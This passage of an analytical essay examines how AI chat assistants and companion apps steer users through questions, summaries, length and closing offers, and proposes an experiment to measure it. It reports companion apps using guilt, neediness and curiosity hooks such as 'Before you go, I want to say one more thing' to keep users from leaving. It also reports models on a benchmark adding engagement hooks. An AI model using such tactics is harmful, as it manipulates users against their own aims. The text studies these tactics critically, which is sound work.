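The average for the first five is 37.4%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included implying that the character would suffer, hinting at something the user would miss, and describing the character physically holding the user back. Flourish shows that a companion can let people leave. It is run by a public benefit corporation and had no paid extras at the time, which fits the idea that business incentives matter, but one app is weak evidence for that.

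To test whether such replies work, the researchers ran an experiment with 1,161 American adults. Each chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, built on GPT-4, and then said goodbye. Jessie replied with either a polite farewell or one of five messages modelled on the apps' replies. Participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply, in part | Average extra seconds | Average extra messages from the user |
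|---|---|---|
| "Goodbye and take care." | 16 | 0.2 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 98 | 3.6 |
| "No, you're not going." | 63 | 1.6 |
| "You're just going to leave?" | 55 | 1.5 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 |

De Freitas and colleagues report increases of up to 14 times, a figure that is large partly because people who got the polite farewell sent almost nothing more. The most effective reply kept people for another minute and a half on average, and their extra messages were only about five words long. Still, a single sentence caused this, and an app can send one whenever a user says goodbye.

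"Before you go, I want to say one more thing" works much like Tom's question about the brakes. It reopens the conversation, and the obvious next turn is "What is it?" The researchers read 50 of the conversations that continued after this reply, and in every one the participant expressed curiosity. Participants answered the other replies more out of politeness. Across all the continued conversations the researchers read, 75% of participants said again that they were leaving, and 43% answered politely. One participant offered to come back after eight that evening, just after Jessie had grabbed them by the arm. When a person says goodbye and gets a plea in return, the closing is only half finished, and many participants tried to complete it.

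Questionnaires supported this account. Curiosity helped explain the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger helped explain why people wrote more, often to protest, after all five manipulative replies. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the extra time. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after 15.

These goodbyes were somewhat artificial, because the researchers told participants to say goodbye when their time was up. Some may also have thought that answering Jessie was part of the job. Random assignment means that Jessie's replies caused the differences, but a user who needs to leave might be less likely to stay.

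The most effective reply also seems to carry the least risk for a company. When 1,137 other people each read one of these exchanges, they rated all five tactics as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. The needy and forceful replies made them much more inclined to give up the app and warn others about it, but the "One more thing" reply did neither. A company that tracked only cancellations and complaints would have little reason to remove it.

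### Measuring engagement hooks

An ordinary assistant could use the same tactic without mentioning loneliness. It might end an answer about resigning with "There's one mistake almost everyone makes here. Want to know what it is?" If the mistake matters, the assistant should have included it in the answer.

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests for endings of this kind. It defines an engagement hook as any tactic that prolongs the conversation, encourages return visits or fosters emotional dependence "beyond what users actually asked for". Its benchmark covers nine behaviours, including engagement hooks, flattery and claims to have feelings. The 969 opening messages come from real ChatGPT conversations, a third of them unchanged and the rest rewritten. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, judges the replies.

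Of the 26 models tested, xAI's Grok 4.7 used hooks least, and the model that used them most had a rate more than 50 percentage points higher. Claude Opus 4.6 used a hook in 36% of the relevant tests, and in 34% when it could reason at length beforehand. Across all nine behaviours, xAI's models went from the highest rate of violations (67%) to the lowest (14%) in 19 months, so habits like these evidently aren't fixed features of language models.

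Huang and colleagues chose messages that had already drawn a violation from at least one older model. Their tests therefore concentrate on conversations where trouble is likely, and the 36% does not measure how often Claude used hooks in everyday chats. The researchers also say that a violation is a behaviour linked to risk, not proof that anyone came to harm.

Hooks were the least stable of the nine behaviours. When the researchers slightly reworded a user's message without changing its meaning, the verdict on hooks changed in 14 of 36 comparisons. Some of these changes may come from the models' own variation, since each reworded message got a new reply. The verdict also depends on the judge. Two people agreed on whether there was a hook in 19 of 20 replies. Claude Opus 4.6 matched the human verdicts 82.5% of the time, while GPT-5.4 matched them 57.5% of the time, not much better than chance.

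This definition comes closer to what worries people about steering than the ChatGPT study's does, because it excludes questions that help with the user's request. But using it requires someone to judge what the user asked for. Anyone can see whether a message ends with a question, but people may reasonably disagree about whether a request for help with a resignation letter also covered the handover.

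### The case for closing offers

Users often don't know what an assistant can do. Someone who asks how to word a resignation letter may not realise that the assistant could also check the notice period in her contract. The first-time buyer couldn't have asked about early repayment charges because she had never heard of them, but she could say yes to "Would you like to know what happens if you sell early?"

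An offer is also easy to ignore. Ruth would seem rude on the phone if she said nothing about the brakes, but in chat she can type a different question or leave without keeping anyone waiting. In the donated histories, users ignored more than half of the suggestions in messages they replied to, and others must have left without replying.

The defence is weaker for AI companions. Users took up suggestions more often when they treated ChatGPT as a companion, and many of Jessie's users kept answering politely after they had said goodbye. People may find a question harder to ignore if they feel they are talking to someone.

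Accepting an offer also takes less effort than thinking of a question. "Yes" is one word, and the user may be tired or unsure what she wants. The woman with the difficult manager may accept the note about openings before deciding whether she wants to change teams. The donated histories can't show how often people accept an offer this way and later regret it.

Developers can keep much of the benefit by rewording the offer. The statement "I can draft a note if you decide to ask about other teams" makes the offer while leaving the decision open, and it puts less pressure on her to reply than a question would. A developer could test whether this matters by randomly giving users answers that end with a question, a statement like this one, or no offer. The number of extra messages would be a poor measure of success, because Jessie's "one more thing" would easily score highest. It would be better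 to ask users a week later whether they got what they came for and whether they still agree with what they decided.

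## Which limits on an assistant's turns reduce steering, and which move it elsewhere

A limit on an assistant's turns succeeds only if it reduces the influence a user would object to and leaves her about as well informed as before. An assistant that answered "Okay" to everything wouldn't persuade anyone, but users would learn nothing from it. Suppose a user plans to resign in March, then reconsiders when the assistant tells her she would lose her bonus. She wouldn't object to being influenced in this way. A limit that kept the assistant from telling her would appear to succeed in an experiment that measured persuasion, but it would harm her.

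Limits can also fail by moving influence elsewhere. If a developer bans offers at the end of messages, the assistant might put the same suggestion into a summary, such as "So you'd like to look at other teams." Philosophers have several accounts of manipulation, and whether this would qualify depends on the account.

### Hidden influence, bypassed reason, trickery and pressure

In their 2019 work on online manipulation, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which affects someone's decision in a way that the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily notice. By this definition, the form of a turn matters a great deal. "When do you plan to hand in your notice?" hides the assumption that the user has decided to leave, and a summary that drops the word "mostly" hides a change to what the user said.

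But some manipulation is obvious to the user. When the companion app replied, "I'll just be here on my own," the user could see that the message was meant to keep her from leaving, and she stayed anyway.

Other philosophers say that manipulation bypasses reason. Cass Sunstein calls an influence manipulative if it doesn't sufficiently engage a person's capacity to reflect and deliberate. On this account, a length cap would help if people are impressed by the number of claims an AI makes instead of weighing them, but whether they are is still unknown. Moti Gorin objects that a manipulator can work entirely through good reasons. On his view, an AI that would argue either side of a policy equally readily might be manipulating people even when everything it tells them is true.

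Robert Noggle describes manipulation as closer to trickery, in which the manipulator tries to give someone a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, a fear out of proportion to the danger, or attention to the wrong thing. This kind of manipulation depends least on the form of a turn, since an assistant can lie in one word. Still, a question can create a false belief without asserting anything, as the question about the robbers' car did.

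Some philosophers also count pressure that falls short of a threat, such as nagging or making a refusal awkward, as steering. Such pressure is mainly relevant to how an assistant ends its turn.

A rule against ending turns with offers might reduce pressure without affecting hidden assumptions, and a length cap might do little about either. Developers have written rules for most parts of a turn, but they seldom present them as protection against manipulation.

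### What Anthropic tells Claude

Anthropic publishes the system prompts (the developer's instructions) for its Claude chat apps. Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), the Russian edition of a page that gives the prompt in English, contains the version dated 9 June 2026. Its *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) contains a prompt for a different model, dated 9 November 2026.

| Part of the turn | Claude Fable 5, June | Claude Opus 5, November |
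|---|---|---|
| Questions | At most one per reply, and try to answer before asking for clarification | The same |
| Length | Shorter replies are safer if a conversation "feels risky or off" | The same, plus brief replies in general |
| Saying back | No reflective listening that amplifies bad feelings | The same, plus no quoting or paraphrasing the user in general |
| Explaining the user | No claims about her motives or mental state, and no diagnosis she hasn't mentioned | No diagnosis |
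| Endings | No attempt to get another turn from someone who is leaving, and no encouragement to keep talking | Only the rule about someone who is leaving |

If a user showed signs of disordered eating, the June prompt also barred Claude from attributing their eating to a relationship, trauma or life circumstance they hadn't named. Anthropic called such an explanation "speculation presented as insight". Claude could repeat what the person had said and ask what connections they saw. This is very close to the difference between Madill's therapist, who supplied the anger, and one who asked about it. The rule covered only eating, but the general rule against speculating about people's motives should have ruled out telling the woman with the difficult manager, "So you find it hard to stand up to your manager."

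The November prompt has neither of those rules, but its instruction not to paraphrase would also rule out that summary. Anthropic's stated reason is that quoting people's words back to them can seem rude. The instruction could either reduce steering or increase it. An assistant that never says "So it's your manager, not the work" can't get the user to confirm a slanted version of her problem. But if it has misunderstood her, she loses the chance to correct the mistake before it shapes the advice.

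The instruction to be brief has a similar drawback. Claude is supposed to keep "disclaimers and caveats" short and give most of the reply to the main answer. This is sensible for readers who are tired of boilerplate, but it could also lead Claude to play down a caveat that matters, such as the early repayment charge on a mortgage.

Both prompts allow for one case in which a short answer misleads. If someone asks for a yes, a no or a single word on a complex or contested issue, Claude can decline to answer that briefly and explain why. So Anthropic treats brevity as the safer choice in some conversations and as a risk in others, which seems right, and it leaves Claude to judge which applies.

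In June 2026, Claude's system prompt barred it from asking people to keep talking, expressing a wish that they would, or repeatedly saying that it was willing to go on. In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, Breunig (2026) compares that prompt with the September version and finds that the whole passage is gone. He guesses, charitably, that it had made Claude end conversations too abruptly or, less charitably, that people were using Claude less. Anthropic might also have trained the behaviour into the model and no longer needed the instruction.

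The published prompts can't show which limits reduce steering, partly because they are incomplete. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, asked Fable 5.1 about its tool for ending conversations, and it described rules that don't appear in the published text. He also tried an example from the prompt, in which a parent wants a birthday banner. Claude drew one and then kept to the limit of one question, but that question offered three changes: adding the boy's name, adding his age, or changing the colours.

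### What OpenAI tells ChatGPT

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the newest version, which is organised around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves". OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed style guidance. Style is now supposed to depend more on each user's preferences, according to *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) from the German news site KIberblick.

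Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the two versions similar in philosophy and in practice. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give no guidance on hard cases.

The earlier version, OpenAI (2025), is more specific about turns. It told the assistant never to steer a user, directly or indirectly, "in pursuit of an agenda of its own". Steering included psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts, and the "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". This rule is about the assistant's aims, whereas most of Anthropic's are about the form of its messages. A reader can check whether a message contains two questions, but can't tell from one transcript whether the assistant had an agenda. However, a rule about aims also covers omissions, which can't be found by counting questions or words.

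OpenAI's advice on clarifying questions resembled Anthropic's: the assistant should usually attempt an answer and state its assumptions. If a user asks about colleges in Rochester, it should assume they mean the city in New York and say so. But when a user wants a Valentine's card for their husband, OpenAI's example reply asks what tone they want and whether there are memories to include before writing anything. Asking both questions would break Anthropic's limit of one, but would probably produce a better card.

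The two companies disagree more about length. OpenAI wanted longer answers where a subject needs "nuance or sensitivity", while Anthropic tells Claude that shorter ones are safer when a conversation feels wrong. OpenAI may be thinking of someone with a small claims case, and Anthropic of a user who might be planning to hurt someone. But a long conversation about a marriage could fall under either rule.

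In OpenAI's examples, the right reply to a user's thanks depends on whether the user has begun to close the conversation, a distinction relevant to Schegloff and Sacks's work on closings. If the user thanks the assistant and writes "Talk to you later!", the assistant should say goodbye, and asking whether there is anything else counts as a violation. If the user writes only "thank you", then "Anything else I can help you with?" is correct. The assistant was also supposed to ask questions that helped it tailor the conversation, "not merely to keep the conversation going".

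Yet many of the replies that OpenAI presented as correct end with a question. An answer about adopting a dog ends by offering more information, and one about encryption ends by asking whether the user has ever looked at network traffic with a particular tool. In the study of donated ChatGPT histories, every such reply would have counted as an attempt at steering.

OpenAI has since tried to reduce the crudest endings. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) reports an update on 16 March 2026 to reduce "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…" and "If you want…". An update in May cut down on overly long replies. The notes give no figures for either change.

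### Limits and channels

No developer has published tests of how these rules affect steering, so the table below draws on other evidence. It compares five limits across five channels through which an assistant can influence someone. Entries marked "AI" have support from an experiment with an AI system, those marked "clinic" have support from studies of doctors, therapists or their patients, and those marked "inferred" are only reasoning from such evidence.

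| Limit | Volume of claims | Question wording | Formulation | Ending | Choice of what to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length cap | Falls (AI) | Little change (clinic) | Little change (clinic) | Little change (AI) | May get worse (inferred) |
| One question per turn | No change (inferred) | Fewer questions, each as strong (clinic) | May increase (inferred) | The question may move to the end (inferred) | Assistant knows less about what matters to her (inferred) |
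| No closing offer | No change (inferred) | Only questions in the last line go (inferred) | May increase (inferred) | Less pressure to go on (AI) | Options she hasn't heard of stay hidden (inferred) |
| User's own words only | Almost disappears (inferred) | No new assumptions (inferred) | Additions go, selection stays (clinic) | No offers of anything new (inferred) | Becomes the main channel (clinic) |
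| User opens each topic | Falls only outside her topics (inferred) | Little change within a topic (clinic) | Little change within a topic (clinic) | No offers of new topics (inferred) | Gets worse, because warnings go too (inferred) |

Fifteen of the 25 entries are inferred. Only two rest on experiments that come close to testing the limit itself: the persuasion contest with capped messages and the test of Jessie's replies to goodbyes. The second involved a companion, so it is weak evidence about an offer to draft a note. It is also why we don't expect a length cap to reduce steering at the end of a conversation, since a single sentence was enough to keep people from leaving.

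The clinical entries come from spoken conversations and may not apply to chat. Those on question wording rely mainly on the "something else" trial, in which a single short question produced the effect. Those on selection rely largely on counts of which remarks followed which in therapy.

The last column is the most worrying because none of the five limits clearly makes omissions less likely, and four could make them worse. The clearest example is the rule that the user must open each topic, which would forbid even an unprompted warning that two medicines interact. Any workable version needs an exception for danger, and the assistant then has to decide what is dangerous enough to raise.

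### The substitution problem

Suppose an employer gives its staff an assistant for worries about work and instructs it to reduce resignations. An employee writes that she is thinking of leaving, mostly because of her manager, but that the work is fine. With no limits, the assistant could send 300 words on the risks of changing jobs. With a 20-word limit, it could ask, "What would you miss most about the work?" If it may not ask questions, it could write, "So there's a lot about this job you'd like to keep."

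An assistant limited to a short reply in the user's own words, on a topic she opened, with no question or offer, could still write, "The work is fine." That reply would encourage her to talk about the half of her message that suits the employer.

If a rule bans one method of steering, an assistant can switch to the next best one, so the rule removes only the difference between their effects. In the goodbye experiment, "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" kept people for 82 seconds longer than a polite farewell did. The next most effective reply, "No, you're not going," kept them for 47 seconds longer. If the app switched to the second reply, banning only the first would remove 35 of the 82 seconds, or about 43% of the effect. Banning every reply meant to keep the user would remove all of it. This is a reason to doubt rules that ban particular phrases, such as "If you want…".

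An assistant can substitute one form of steering for another without planning to. Suppose a company trains its model to produce answers that users rate highly or that keep them chatting, and then adds a penalty for length. Training will favour whatever short messages score best. If leading questions score well, the model will ask more of them, though nobody intended it to.

An example in the 2025 Model Spec shows how easily a rule against one kind of leading leaves others in place. A user writes that she isn't sure she likes her boyfriend anymore and asks whether to break up with him. OpenAI counts a plain yes as a violation because it makes the decision for her. In the reply OpenAI approves, the assistant tells her that only she can decide. It then says it sounds as though she is working out what the change in her feelings means, and suggests she think back to when things started to change.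 The reply contains no advice, but it does contain a formulation, followed by a question that directs her attention to what went wrong. Asking what she still liked about him would have respected her autonomy just as much and might have led her to a different conclusion.

This is probably still the better reply, because it takes the idea of a change from her own word "anymore" and she can ignore the question. But a rule against answering for the user has not stopped the assistant from influencing the answer.

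It is unknown how much influence an AI under a length cap would regain by switching to other methods of persuasion. Human persuaders in the 2026 contest apparently did about as well without relying mainly on facts, so other methods may work, at least when people use them. No experiment has tested whether an AI's questions become more leading when its length is capped and it can choose its own method.

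### Whether short moves are easier to refuse

Defenders of a length cap can fairly reply that even if an assistant switches to questions and summaries, it has to make its moves one at a time, and the user can answer each one. For example, a user can easily reject the claim "you find it hard to stand up to your manager" when it makes up most of a message.

A user who catches one such move may also become warier of the rest, as people did in the quiz experiment after seeing through one of Claude's wrong answers. If the user has the same chance p of noticing each move, independently of the others, then over n moves

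chance of noticing at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a user has a 10% chance of noticing each move, she has a 65% chance of noticing at least one in ten. If the chance is 1%, that drops to just under 10%. So the argument depends heavily on how noticeable a single move is, and the evidence on that is mixed.

People don't always notice when they are being steered. Jessie's needy and forceful replies put people off, but "one more thing" did not, and a witness who is trying to remember where the robbers parked isn't thinking about whether they had a car. Being able to refuse a suggestion also helps less when it keeps coming back. Madill's client noticed and objected, but agreed three sessions later.

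A chatbot that writes shorter messages may also send more of them, as OverlapBot did, which gives it more chances to steer the user. A cap on message length would work better if combined with a limit on how often the assistant can return to a suggestion the user has turned down.

A cap on message length probably reduces steering overall by an assistant that is arguing for something, because presenting many facts is an effective way to persuade and the alternatives are easier to notice. The case is much weaker for an assistant whose influence doesn't depend on long messages, such as a companion designed to keep the user talking.

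### Influence nobody asked for

In most of these experiments, researchers told the AI to persuade. Ordinary users usually ask for something else, and any persuasion comes along with the help. In an example from OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, a user who is sick of missing promotions plans to quit the next day and asks for a resignation letter. OpenAI counts simply writing the letter as a violation. In the approved reply, before drafting anything, the assistant recalls from earlier conversations that the user is saving for a home, points out that quitting without another job could delay that, and lists other things to consider.

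A good friend might do the same. The assistant is open about its reason, so this isn't hidden influence, and a lost down payment is a real consideration. OpenAI also says the intention in such cases is never to persuade, only to make sure the user and the assistant understand each other. But the assistant responded to a request for a letter with an argument for waiting. It raised the topic itself and chose which of the user's goals to mention, when it might have mentioned instead that the user's health was suffering. Holding back the letter also adds some pressure, since the user has to insist to get it. Writing the letter and adding one sentence about the down payment would give the same information with less pressure.

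In its November prompt, Anthropic tells Claude not to volunteer evaluations of politicians or parties, and to leave out critics' and supporters' arguments unless the user wants them. If someone wants help deciding how to vote but hasn't said what they care about, Claude gives a short, neutral rundown, then asks what matters most to them. This order is useful because the person sees all the options before a question can narrow them. No equally specific instruction covers jobs or relationships, where an assistant's unrequested opinion may matter more to the user than its view of a politician.

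Researchers can measure this kind of influence without knowing whether the assistant has an aim. They could send it a thousand differently worded requests for a resignation letter and count how many replies include a reason to stay and how many a reason to leave. If 300 include a reason to stay and 20 a reason to leave, the assistant leans towards staying, and across millions of users that lean could keep a lot of people in jobs they had meant to leave. They could repeat the count with a cap on reply length to see whether the unrequested reasons are among the first things the assistant cuts or the last.

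### An experiment to separate the channels

To find out which limits reduce steering and which only move it elsewhere, researchers need a choice that an assistant can influence in several ways but that can't hurt anyone much. One possibility is a choice between two free courses, one in public speaking and one in time management. Each participant describes a problem at work to an assistant, then chooses a course and receives it. Before and after the conversation, they rate their preference from 0 (certainly time management) to 100 (certainly public speaking).

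The researchers secretly instruct the assistant to favour one randomly chosen course. The assistant could list the benefits of public speaking, ask "When did you last stay quiet in a meeting?", or sum up the problem as "So you find it hard to speak up." The assistant's influence is half the difference between the average final ratings given by people it steered towards one course and by people steered towards the other.

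Each restriction targets one channel:

| Channel | Restriction |
|---|---|
| Volume of claims | At most 50 words per message, sent without delay |
| Question wording | No questions |
| Formulation | No summing up of what the participant said |
| Ending | No question, suggestion or offer in the last sentence |
| Choice of what to leave out | The assistant must mention the main drawback of both courses |

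A sixth group gets all five restrictions together, and each of the six groups has two versions. In the first, the assistant is told about the restriction and can plan around it. In the second, the assistant writes without the restriction and another model edits each message before the participant sees it, much as a second model shortened the bot's messages in the Hebrew study. The assistant's conversation history keeps the unedited messages, so the editing is hidden from it. Some of its replies will therefore not quite fit what the participant has read, and the researchers would have to check for this.

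Comparing the two versions measures substitution. If N is the assistant's influence without limits, F its influence when an editor removes the channel, and K its influence when it knows about the restriction, then

share of lost influence recovered = (K − F) / (N − F)

If N were 14 points, F 8 and K 12 (invented figures), the assistant would have recovered 4 of the 6 points it lost, or two-thirds. A share near zero would mean that the limit works even against an assistant trying to evade it. If F is about the same as N, the channel had little effect even without the limit, so the share is meaningless.

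With an unrestricted group and one whose assistant has no aim, there are 14 groups. The size of each depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. If final ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, then an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 4 points in influence, about what the cap removed in the 2026 contest, requires

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 4² = about 613 people per group

or roughly 8,600 in all. Earlier persuasion experiments had nearly 77,000 participants, so this is affordable. Differences of 2 points would need four times as many.

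The final rating wouldn't be enough to tell manipulation from advice, so participants would also take a short test on both courses, to show whether a limit had left them less informed. They would describe their work problem again to someone who hadn't seen the chat, to check whether "I find it hard to speak up" had become their own account of it. Then the researchers would tell them which course the assistant had favoured, show them the conversation, and let them mark any message they now objected to and switch courses. Among those who had moved towards the favoured course, people who kept it may have taken good advice. The number who switched, compared with the number in the group whose assistant had no aim, would be a better measure of whether a limit had protected anyone.
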